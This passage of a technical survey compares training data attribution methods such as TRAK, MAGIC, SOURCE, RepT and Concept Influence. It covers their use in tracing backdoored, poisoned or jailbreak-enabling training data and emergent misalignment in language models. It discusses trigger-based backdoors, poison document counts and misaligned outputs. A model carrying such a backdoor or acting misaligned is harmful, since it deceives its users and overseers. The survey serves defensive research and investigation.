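Ilyas and Engstrom used TRAK and EK-FAC as baselines for MAGIC in April 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,608 Wikipedia passages and used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2B on about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers. They then removed small random shares of the data, starting at 1%, retrained, and measured the loss on each query. The queries were 50 held-out passages for GPT-2 and 32 exam questions for Gemma.

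TRAK and EK-FAC had an LDS below 0.4 throughout, and on Gemma, with 1% of the data removed, they did no better than guessing. Ilyas and Engstrom explain how TRAK works but don't report how many models they averaged or how far they compressed the gradients. Both settings strongly affect TRAK's accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much better TRAK could have done with different settings.

This test may understate TRAK's accuracy because every retraining used the same random seed, whereas Park and colleagues designed TRAK to predict the average of many training runs. If documents' effects in one run differ greatly from their average effects across runs, even a perfect prediction of the average would score badly.

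This is probably not the whole explanation, because EK-FAC also failed on Gemma even though it computes influence from a single trained model instead of averaging over runs. The defence is also little help to someone investigating one deployed chatbot.

### Using small models to study large ones

Computing TRAK scores for a large model over a whole pretraining corpus takes a lot of compute. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether a smaller model can be used instead. They computed TRAK scores with language models of 125 million to 760 million parameters and used the scores to choose pretraining data from a pool of 80 million sequences. They then trained a 760-million-parameter model on the chosen data, about 9% of the pool.

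The chosen data gave better results than randomly selected data on two tests, answering questions about a passage and predicting a passage's last word. The gain didn't shrink until training the smaller model took about a quarter as much computation as training the large one, which is roughly the case for a model with 350 million parameters. Data chosen using the smallest model still gave better results than random data.

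This is the most practical success for TRAK on language models so far, but the task was easier than tracing a single output. Khaddaj and colleagues averaged scores over many target examples and selected millions of sequences, so errors in individual scores could cancel out.

They also dropped the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct answer, because it becomes zero when the model is very confident and makes the attribution score zero too. In the earlier example of 250 memorised copies, this factor let a harmless document outrank the poison. Without it, each copy would score $1/250=0.004$ and the harmless document 0.0004, so the poison would rank first. Khaddaj and colleagues report that dropping the factor doesn't reduce accuracy and often improves it, but Park and colleagues found the opposite on images of cats and dogs. An investigator who suspects that the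 model has memorised the poison could compute the rankings with and without the factor.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested more directly how closely the effects of training data on small models match those on large ones. They trained small and large models on ten kinds of data, such as Wikipedia articles, books and scientific papers, and compared their losses on six test sets. Data that lowered the loss of a 57-million-parameter model generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, although training the larger model took 175 times as much computation. On some tests, this held even when the small model did no better than guessing.

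The agreement was weaker for a model with about 40 million parameters on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. It also varied between individual examples. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the small and large models responded similarly for most examples, but on SQuAD they often didn't.

The researchers used only image classifiers to test whether TRAK scores themselves carry over from small models to larger ones. In those tests, using a model up to 1,000 times smaller lowered the LDS from 0.21 to no less than 0.19. This may not hold for poisoned text. Replacing Wikipedia with books changes the whole corpus, while a poisoner may add only a few hundred documents. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor also worked far less often in their smallest model than in their largest, and a small model that hasn't learned the planted behaviour can't be used to find the documents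 that cause it.

Using a smaller model reduces computation roughly in proportion to the reduction in model size. For the 760-million-parameter model, Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that scoring the pool takes about 38 times as much computation as training, because the pool is much larger than the training set and compressing the gradients is computationally intensive. Using the 350-million-parameter model instead cuts the total by slightly more than half.

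### Which results are comparable

The table lists the main results for TRAK on language models and includes the music model for comparison. Removals were random except where noted.

| Source | Model | Training | Share of data removed | Models averaged by TRAK | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | mT5-small | Fine-tuned | 1.1%, top-ranked | 10 | Accuracy down 34% |
| Park and colleagues | BERT, a classifier | Fine-tuned | 50% | 100 | LDS 0.589 |
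| Deng and colleagues | Text and music models with 11 and 13 million parameters | From scratch | 50% | 1, 10 or 50 | LDS clearly above zero only with averaging |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2-small | From scratch | 50% | 1 | LDS 0.127 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | GPT-2 | Fine-tuned | 1% or more | Not reported | LDS below 0.4 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B | Fine-tuned with LoRA | 1% | Not reported | No better than chance |
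| Khaddaj and colleagues | 760 million parameters | From scratch | About 91%, lowest-ranked | Several | Better than random selection |

Neither a fall in accuracy nor an improvement from data selection can be converted into an LDS, and LDS figures are comparable only within a single test. BERT's 0.589 and GPT-2-small's 0.127 come from tests that differ in task, training and number of models averaged, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much harder text generation is.

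The share of data removed also affects the score. If the effects of examples add up, the variance between random subsets is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ now stands for the share removed. This is 0.25 when half the data are missing and 0.0099 when 1% are, or about 25 times less. Suppose that, with half the data removed, chance in training adds 0.4 times as much variance as the data do. A perfect predictor of the average would then score

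$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.4}}\approx0.85$$

With 1% removed, chance would add about ten times as much variance as the data, and the same perfect predictor would score only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+10}}\approx0.30$$

This calculation assumes one retraining per subset, with a new seed each time. Ilyas and Engstrom's fixed seed removes any variation that affects every subset equally, so 0.30 isn't an upper limit for TRAK in their test. The calculation still means that a low LDS after removing 1% of the data can't be compared directly with a low LDS after removing half.

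## Tracing through the whole training run

Influence functions and TRAK work mainly from gradients of finished models. Unrolled differentiation instead follows a document's effect through every later training step. It treats the training run as one calculation and differentiates the query with respect to each example's weight in the loss, which gives a metagradient. The method doesn't require training to reach a minimum or the Hessian to be invertible, and it accounts for the optimiser and the order of the data.

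### How MAGIC works backwards

Ilyas and Engstrom published MAGIC, which computes metagradients exactly, in April 2025. Let $w$ be the list of example weights, all equal to 1 in the original run, and $f(w)$ the query's value after training with those weights. The prediction for other weights is

$$f(w)\approx f(\mathbf 1)+g^{\top}(w-\mathbf 1),\qquad g=\nabla_w f(\mathbf 1)$$

Removing a group of documents should therefore change the query by minus the sum of their entries in the metagradient $g$. Like an influence function, this gives a linear estimate, but its slope comes from the actual training run.

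The state $s_t$ before step $t$ consists of the model's parameters and everything the optimiser carries from step to step, such as running averages of past gradients. After ordinary training for $T$ steps, MAGIC goes through them in reverse:

1. Compute $\Delta_T$, the gradient of the query with respect to the final state.
2. Load the state and the batch of examples from the last step.
3. Compute $\beta_t$, the effect on the query of changing each example's weight in that step alone.
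4. Compute $\Delta_t$, the gradient of the query with respect to the state before that step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier step, and add up all the $\beta_t$ to get $g$.

The chain rule gives the two quantities:

$$\beta_t=\left(\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w}\right)^{\top}\Delta_{t+1},\qquad \Delta_t=\left(\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\top}\Delta_{t+1}$$

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0, and is trained with a learning rate of 0.5. Document A has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2$ and document B has the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$. A training step on A moves $\theta$ from 0 to 2, and a step on B then moves it to 1. The query is the final value of $\theta$. B's step changed $\theta$ by −1, so B's influence is −1. B's step also halves any earlier change in $\theta$, so A's change of 2 gives A an influence of $2\times0.5=1$.

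These influences correctly predict a final value of 0 without A and 2 without B. If both are missing, the predicted changes cancel and give 1, but the true final value is 0. The effects of separate removals therefore may not add, even when each slope is exact. If training had used B first, A's influence would have been 2 and B's would have been 0.

### Recreating the states

Storing every state from a 10,000-step run that fully fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters would take 960 TB. Each state takes 96 GB because the optimiser Adam keeps two running averages alongside each parameter, and each number takes four bytes.

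MAGIC uses the REPLAY algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). REPLAY splits the training run into $k$ segments, saves only the state at the start of each, and repeats a segment's training when it needs the states inside. It splits long segments again in the same way. For a run of $T$ steps, this requires storing about $k\log_k T$ states and running the training $1+\log_k T$ times. For 1,024 steps, $k=2$ means about 20 stored states and 11 runs, while $k=32$ means about 64 states and 3 runs. The library by Quirke and colleagues adds a scheme in which computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and storage grows with the square root of that number.

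The repeated training must reproduce the original states, so the order of the data and every random choice have to stay fixed. The method can also be applied beyond text. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC and REPLAY to estimate how each demonstration in a robot's training data affects its behaviour.

### Why training has to be smooth

A slope is useful only if it stays roughly constant when the documents' weights change a little. Doubling a small change in a document's weight should roughly double the change in the query. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often doesn't meet this condition and produces metagradients that are infinite or don't help improve the training setup.

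Adam is one source of trouble. It divides each step by the square root of $v$, a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of $\sqrt v$ is infinite at $v=0$. Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the root. For Gemma-2B the constant was $10^{-6}$, which limits the slope to

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{10^{-6}}}=500$$

Testing a training setup for smoothness takes three runs: one with the original data, one with a small change to that data, and one with twice that change. If training is smooth, the second half of the change should move most parameters in the same direction as the first half. For an image classifier, Engstrom and colleagues made training smoother by widening the network, moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its outputs, with little loss of accuracy.

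Ilyas and Engstrom also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training at the start can be enough to make the rest of the run smooth, but the trace then can't cover the data from those steps. An investigator can't change the settings of a finished run, so if its metagradients are unusable, they have to train again with smoother settings. The resulting trace explains the new model instead of the suspect one.

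### How accurate MAGIC is and what it costs

In the Gemma-2B test where TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score (LDS) was about 0.97 when a random 1% of the data was removed. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly without rescaling. Its scores fell as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, because the true response curves away from MAGIC's linear prediction.

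How quickly accuracy falls as more data is removed depends on the training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports an LDS of 0.91 for an image classifier with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the score was above 0.99 in both cases. That fine-tuning lasted only 256 steps and used a low learning rate, which left less room for error in the linear approximation.

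MAGIC takes about 3 to 5 times as much computation to answer a single query as it takes to train the model. For one query on an image classifier, it took 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC has to repeat the work for each query, so fifty queries would take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs. The computation for the other two methods barely rises with the number of queries. An investigator with fifty examples of the same bad behaviour can avoid the repeated work by adding the examples' log-probabilities together and treating the sum as one query.

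### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, which approximates the exact calculation from a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradients and Hessian as constant within each.

Each step of stochastic gradient descent multiplies an earlier change in the parameters by $1-\eta\sigma$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the curvature in that direction. B's step did this in the example above, with a factor of $1-0.5\times1=0.5$. Over a segment of $K$ steps with constant curvature, the factor becomes

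$$(1-\eta\sigma)^K\approx e^{-\eta K\sigma}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, about 0.005% of a change survives 100 steps in a direction with curvature 1, compared with 99% in a direction with curvature 0.001. The effect of a document seen early in training therefore lasts mainly in directions with low curvature.

Adding up the effects of using a document at different points in the segment gives the factor

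$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}\approx\frac{1}{\sigma+\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\eta K}$$

This is the damped inverse used in an ordinary influence function, so an ordinary influence function is roughly SOURCE with a single segment. The formula also justifies a specific amount of damping, 0.1 in this case, which users of influence functions otherwise have to choose by hand.

With several segments, SOURCE can estimate how much of a pretraining document's effect survived fine-tuning, which a single influence function can't do. It averages over the positions in training where the document could have appeared, so it doesn't require knowing the step at which the model saw it. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments, which takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC.

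SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC on nearly all the tasks tested. Its advantage was clearest when training had stopped early or had used two datasets in turn. However, the tests with two datasets used small image classifiers, and the largest language model had 120 million parameters, so the results provide little evidence of how well SOURCE would trace poisoned pretraining data in a modern chatbot.

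### In-Run Data Shapley: adding up effects during training

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, measure contributions while training is still going on. At each step, their method divides the change in the query among the examples in the batch. When the query is a loss, the simplest version gives example $z$ the share

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{query}}\cdot\nabla\ell_z$$

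and adds up these shares over the run. This is what TracIn would compute if it used every step instead of a few checkpoints. The sum of all the scores approximately equals the total change in the query during training, but a score isn't the effect of removing the example. In the one-parameter model, A would get 2 and B −1, which add up to the final value of 1. Removing A would lower the final value by only 1, because B's step undid half of what A had done.

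A second version adds a term for interactions within a batch. Near copies of a document in the same batch share the credit, so an investigator should add up the scores of near-identical texts, as with TRAK. On GPT-2, the estimated change at each step was generally within 10% of the true change for the simple version and 4% for the second.

The simple version adds almost no time to training, because it gets the dot products from values that training already computes. Wang and colleagues used it while pretraining GPT-2 on the Pile, a large text collection, and found that about 16% of the data had negative value. Removing those data made training faster and improved the model. However, *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the query has to exist before training starts. To trace an output that turns up after release, the developer would have to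 run the training again.

The original method also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that scores based on that assumption had a correlation of only about 0.11 with true contributions under Adam, although another comparison gave 0.74. Their version for Adam had a correlation above 0.99 and kept about 95% of normal training speed. That correlation measures agreement with changes during training, not with the results of retraining without a document.

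Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied a related method that also follows an example's effect through later steps. They removed an example from a single training step, repeated the rest of the run and compared the result with the method's prediction. At the lowest learning rates, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 on GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. At the highest rate they tried on Llama, the corrected method reached only 0.28. In image classifiers, errors also grew with the number of steps that followed, so poison from early in training is probably harder to score than poison from near the end.

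### The methods on the same model

In June 2026, Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They used 50 queries and checked the methods' predictions against 400 retrained models.

| Method | What it uses | LDS | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 | ±0.005 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 | ±0.039 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 | ±0.015 |
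| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 | ±0.015 |

Using more of the training run gave better predictions, but most of the gain came from the exact calculation. SOURCE's predictions account for about 15% of the variation in the retrained models' ranks, and MAGIC's for about 97%. The comparison probably favours MAGIC somewhat, because SOURCE estimates an average over different orders of the data, and MAGIC could hardly have scored 0.983 if the retrained models had used different random seeds. Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to exact unrolling that time and computing power allow.

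MAGIC also supplied the token scores for their removal test on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA on 130 million tokens. The scores estimated each token's effect on the model's loss on a multiple-choice biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-ranked 10% of tokens raised that loss by 0.062, about twenty times as much as removing a random 10%.

This is the strongest evidence so far that exact unrolling works on a model of useful size. Still, removing the top-ranked tokens had a modest effect, raising the loss by 0.062, which lowers the typical probability of a right answer by about 6%. The test also didn't compare MAGIC with EK-FAC or a text classifier, so it doesn't show whether a simpler method would have found equally important tokens.

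### Many queries at once

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed to trace many outputs separately. Their method uses the fact that one backward pass can measure any weighted combination of queries. If $Y$ is a table with a row for each query and a column for each training example, a pass with query weights $z$ returns $z^{\top}Y$, a mixture of the rows. The method runs a limited number of these passes and approximates each row by the closest combination of the resulting mixtures. To find that combination, it follows each backward pass with a forward pass that measures how much each row overlaps with the new mixture.

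They propose two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE minimises the total squared error in the table, so it concentrates on queries with large influence values. SPELL gives all queries similar importance, which suits the LDS. The table shows results for the 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. Each of the 500 queries was the loss on a single token, and the test removed a random 1% of the data.

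| Method | 50 backward passes | 100 backward passes | 500 backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.39 | 0.55 | – |
| Random mixtures | 0.32 | 0.45 | – |
| MAGE | 0.30 | 0.43 | – |
| MAGIC, one query per pass | – | – | 0.995 |

SPELL reaches just over half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the passes. That may be enough to survey a large set of outputs, but an exact trace of a few important outputs is likely to be more useful in an investigation.

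MAGE could be a poor choice for tracing a planted output. In a test with 600 queries and 300 passes, it had an LDS of 0.43 on the quarter of queries with the smallest rows, compared with 0.69 for SPELL and 0.98 for MAGIC. A query with a trigger may have a small row too, because the model may be almost certain of its answer. The gradient is usually small in that case, and the size of a query's row closely followed the size of its gradient.

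### Who can use these methods

MAGIC requires the training data, their exact order, the starting parameters, the optimiser's states and code that reproduces the run. A developer can keep all of these, but must plan for it before training. SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints and the training settings.

Outsiders usually have only the final parameters of an open model such as Llama or Qwen, so they can use these methods only on their own fine-tuning, as Quirke and colleagues note. This still helps a company that has fine-tuned an open model on somebody else's dataset and suspects that the dataset contains poison. However, the trace can't reach poison that was already in the base model. In the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, an exact trace of the clean fine-tuning could correctly give harmless examples high scores, because those examples strengthened the backdoor from pretraining.

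### Pretraining and concentrated poison

Nobody has yet shown that exact unrolling works on the full pretraining of a large language model. The tests on Gemma-2B, GPT-2, the story model and the 7-billion-parameter model covered only fine-tuning. Tracing one output through pretraining would take 3 to 5 times as much computation as the pretraining itself. The straight-line estimate might also be less accurate over a much longer run with higher learning rates.

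The near-perfect scores come from random removals, so they also don't establish what happens when somebody removes all of an attacker's documents. In the earlier example, an attacker planted 500 documents when 250 would have been enough. Slightly lowering the weight of one of them has almost no effect, so its exact metagradient may be close to zero. Adding up 500 such values would predict that removing all the poison makes little difference, but removing it all would eliminate the backdoor.

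Training a new model on a random half of the data and tracing that run might help, because only about 250 planted documents would remain and each would matter more. But the trace would explain the new model, not the original, and it would work only if the new model had at least partly learned the backdoor.

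## Finding poisoned examples in a training set

An investigation can start from an observed bad output or from a suspicion that a dataset is poisoned. Starting from a suspicion is much harder, because there may be no bad output to trace.

### From a bad output to a cleaned model

An investigator who has a bad output can work through these steps:

1. Reproduce the output. Save the exact prompt and run it many times to measure how often the fault appears. A fault that appears once in a hundred answers may just be an unlucky draw.
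2. Form the query, usually from the wrong words alone or from a contrast with a corrected answer.
3. Score the training data. This takes the model's parameters and the data from every stage of training that could be at fault, some of which another company may hold.
4. Read the top of the list and look for something the examples share, such as a phrase, a website or an upload date. A text search for that feature can then find poisoned examples that scored low. People easily see patterns in noise, so it helps to read a random sample of the data as well.
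5. Remove the suspicious examples and their near copies. Removing half of an attacker's 500 documents may change nothing if 250 are enough.
6. Retrain from a checkpoint that predates the poison. As a control, retrain a second model without an equal number of random examples. For a large model, a developer may be able to afford this only for fine-tuning.
7. Test both models on the original prompt, on reworded versions and on ordinary tasks. If the fault used to appear in 1% of answers, the developer needs about 300 answers without it to be 95% confident that the rate is now lower.

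If nobody knows the trigger, investigators can't reproduce the bad behaviour, so they have no obvious output to trace back to the training data. They can instead score the data against examples of behaviour they fear, such as harmful answers, or look for training examples with an unusual influence on ordinary outputs. They also can't confirm a repair, because the original model behaved well too, so a retrained model that behaves well may still contain the backdoor.

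### False alarms in a large corpus

Suppose a corpus contains 250 poisoned documents and 100 million clean ones. A detector catches 95% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones:

$$0.95\times250\approx238\ \text{found},\qquad 0.001\times100{,}000{,}000=100{,}000\ \text{false alarms}$$

Only about one in 420 flagged documents is poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take one person about ten months of full-time work. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 420,000 clean documents.

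The same detector, run on a fine-tuning set with 250 poisoned examples and 4,750 clean ones, would again find about 238 of the poisoned examples, with only about 5 false alarms. High precision on a small, heavily poisoned dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method can search a pretraining corpus.

The developer could also delete everything the detector flags without reading it. This would remove 0.1% of the corpus and leave about 12 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A detector can therefore be useful for removing an attacker's documents even if it is too imprecise to identify them. The main risk is that the false alarms may cluster, so that if the poison concerns one company, the deleted documents could include much of the honest text about that company.

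### Comparing internal states

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (October 2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues tested how well attribution finds a backdoor when the investigator has a triggered answer. They took 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, and poisoned 5% of them by adding a short trigger to the prompt and changing the sentiment of the answer. They fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using LoRA. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on all three.

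They ran similar tests with 250 harmful examples among 5,000, and with 100 false statements among 1,000 examples. The table shows what share of each method's top 100 examples were planted, with the range across models. RepT (representation gradient tracing) is their own method.

| Method | Backdoor | Harmful answers | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Influence functions | 3.1–5.4% | 5.6–22.5% | 27.6–43.4% |
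| LoGra | 4.3–5.6% | 7.5–17.4% | 26.8–52.7% |
| LESS | 4.9–9.8% | 42.5–55.6% | 17.7–25.5% |
| RepT | 99.9–100% | 98.4–100% | 88.2–98.0% |

The gradient methods did little better than chance on the backdoor. Li and colleagues attributed this to how similar the clean and poisoned examples were. They also found that short answers tend to have larger gradients, which distorts rankings based on dot products.

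RepT uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model and that every layer updates. For each training example $m$, it takes two vectors from one layer:

- $h_m$ is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has just read.
- $g_m$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the answer. It describes how that state would have to change to make the answer more likely.

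RepT joins the two vectors end to end, does the same for the bad output $q$, and compares their directions:

$$s(m)=\cos\big([h_m,g_m],\,[h_q,g_q]\big)$$

The investigator runs a small sample of text through the model and picks the layer whose hidden states differ most from those of the previous layer. The last layer also usually works well.

RepT's vectors have thousands of numbers instead of billions because it takes the gradient with respect to a hidden state rather than the parameters. For a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140 hours. RepT can also score individual tokens. When a model had learned to give sodium's symbol, Na, for silver, RepT picked out "Na" in the training examples.

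These results probably overstate how well RepT would do in an investigation. The triggered prompt and all the poisoned prompts contain the same trigger, which alone may make their hidden states similar. The comparison didn't include a text search for the trigger, which would find the same examples. RepT would be more useful to someone who has a triggered prompt but doesn't know which part is the trigger. A harder test would add clean examples that contain the trigger, since similar-looking safe data sharply lowered the score of a simpler method of comparing hidden states in *DATE-LM*.

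The comparison also measured only whether RepT finds planted examples, not whether removing them fixes the model. Even a tiny error rate matters in a large corpus. In the backdoor test on Llama-2, 99.8% of the 250 examples RepT ranked highest were poisoned, so about 0.01% of the clean examples were also in that group. At that rate, RepT would wrongly flag roughly 10,000 documents in a corpus of 100 million.

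### When the bad output is long or varied

A jailbroken answer, in which a model complies with a request it should refuse, can contain hundreds of harmless words. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that these words obscure the unsafe part when the whole answer is used as the query. Their method, DABUF, instead uses confirmed bad training examples as the query. A content classifier picks out fewer than 200 suspicious examples, and people check them. DABUF then ranks all the data by how closely each example's gradient aligns with the query's.

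In one test of DABUF, a fine-tuning set of about 41,800 examples included 97 hidden unsafe conversations. It also included 127 examples of a model responding safely to unsafe requests, which make the unsafe ones harder to find. For Llama-3-8B, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.52 for DABUF and 0.45 for WildGuard, the best of the content classifiers. About half of the 100 examples DABUF ranked highest were unsafe. On a second dataset, with more openly harmful content, WildGuard scored 0.86 and DABUF 0.74.

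Pan and colleagues also removed the 100 examples each method ranked highest and retrained. On the first dataset, the attack success rate for Llama fell from 93.3% to 86.7% with DABUF and to 90.0% with WildGuard. They tested only 30 prompts, so the two methods differ by one answer. The gap was larger for Gemma-2-9B, whose rate was 66.7% with DABUF and 80.0% with WildGuard. But Gemma's rate was 83.3% even when it trained on none of the unsafe conversations, so removing poison alone can't explain the fall. The safe responses left in the filtered data may have helped.

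For short outputs, DABUF uses the model's own answers as the query. Pan and colleagues added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 biographies labelled with occupations. DABUF's area under the curve for finding the biased examples was 0.47 with Llama and 0.53 with Gemma, compared with 0.09 for a general-purpose text embedding, which represents a text's meaning as a vector. They measured bias as the gap between how often the model recognised male physicians as physicians and how often it recognised female ones. Removing the 100 examples that DABUF ranked highest lowered this gap from 0.16 to 0.14 in Llama and from 0.08 to 0.02 in Gemma. Removing the 100 that the embedding ranked highest raised Llama's gap to 0.28, although half of those examples were biased.

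Toxic language is harder to trace because it takes many forms. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried standard influence functions. They pretrained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, used the average gradient of many toxic passages as a query, and removed the documents with the highest scores. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the data lowered it by a third, but made the model much less fluent. Filtering the same data with a toxicity classifier nearly halved the share of prompts that led to toxic text, so the corpus contained toxic documents that influence functions had missed. The comparison is biased in the classifier's favor, because the same classifier was used to measure the toxicity of the model's output.

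IF-Guide changes the query, the scoring and the remedy. Its query is the average gradient of toxic passages minus that of harmless ones, which reduces the effect of common words. It scores single tokens, so a long document can't hide a short toxic passage. It then selects at most 2% of all tokens, starting with documents that contain many high-scoring ones, and includes the neighbours of each selected token. Instead of removing these tokens, it trains the model to avoid them. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens and $p_t$ the probability of token $t$, the new loss is

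$$-\sum_{t\notin T}\log p_t+\sum_{t\in T}\log p_t$$

The second sum has the opposite sign, so training lowers the probability of the selected tokens.

Coalson and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt with a 1-billion-parameter model. At least one was toxic for 59.1% of prompts after ordinary training, 35.7% after filtering with the classifier and 6.5% with IF-Guide. IF-Guide raised perplexity on ordinary text from 18.7 to 22.2, but barely changed it when used only for fine-tuning. The method as a whole works, but these results don't show how much of the gain comes from better attribution, because the filtered models had no penalty for toxic text. No attacker had planted the toxic text, so it is unclear whether penalising an attacker's tokens would remove a backdoor.

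### Harmful effects from harmless-looking data

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a useful test for attribution because the training data and the bad output share almost no words or topics.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (October 2026) tried to trace such outputs. They took two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code and collected the models' misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then scored 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones by how closely each program's gradient matched those of the answers. The table shows how often a random insecure program outscored a random secure one; chance is 50%.

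| Model that computed the gradients | Own family's bad answers, after fine-tuning | Same answers, before fine-tuning | Other family's bad answers, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 86.5% | 43.1% | 83.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 60.4% | 55.2% | 24.7% |

The Mistral result is good evidence that gradients can connect a narrow fault to its wider effects. The Qwen result is too close to chance to help much in finding a few bad examples. Before fine-tuning, both models were near or below chance, so a developer who screened the code with the original model would have learned little. The 24.7% means the insecure programs usually ranked below the secure ones, so the choice of model and query can reverse a ranking.

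Reddy and colleagues also filtered Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients best matched a large set of unsafe answers. To save time, they computed gradients for only the last four blocks of layers in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Scoring took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They then fine-tuned four other models and attacked each with text optimised to make it comply with harmful requests.

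| Fine-tuned model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a judge model | 20% removed by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

These are attack success rates, averaged over three training runs. The headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The comparison with random removals makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. The models also kept most of their ability on other tests. Removing more data didn't help. With 40% removed, the rate for the small Llama model was back at 39.0%. Tulu 3 contained no known poison, and a filter that deletes 188,000 examples doesn't identify the few an attacker might have written.

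Another way to trace a broad trait is to make the trait itself the query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, represent it as a direction $v$ in the model's internal states. The direction can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those states, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates them into many features. If $a(x)$ is the internal state for a text $x$, the query is

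$$f_v(x)=v^{\top}a(x)$$

The usual influence formula then estimates how each training example changes the strength of the trait. In one case, a misaligned model gave violent advice about revenge, with odd remarks about identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions picked out groups of training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence picked out examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

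The method took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, about the same as ordinary influence functions. A much faster version, Vector Filter, took 57 seconds. It scores a training example by how strongly the trait appears in the model's internal state when the model reads the example. Projection Difference, which took 142 seconds, subtracts the score of the model's own answer to the same prompt from the score of the training answer. Suppose one training answer scores 5 where the model's own answer scores 4.5, and another scores 3 where the model's own scores 0. Vector Filter ranks the first higher, but the second would change the model more, because it exceeds the model's own answer by 3 rather than 0.5.

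Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning sets. Half of the examples in each set contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or errors in mathematics. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had another model grade how "evil" its answers were. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four sets. Vector Filter did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical errors. For insecure code, the model's evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full set and about 10 after training on a small, highly ranked part of it.

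Because half of each dataset was faulty, these tests are weak evidence that the method can find rare poison. The investigator also has to know which trait to look for. This requirement is reasonable after a model has given cruel answers, but not when an attacker may have planted any trait.

In 2025 Jaburi and colleagues traced emergent misalignment using a judge's score as the query, so they didn't need to find a direction inside the model. Quirke and colleagues describe how filtering of this kind has matched or beaten a leading content classifier.

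### Searching without a known trigger

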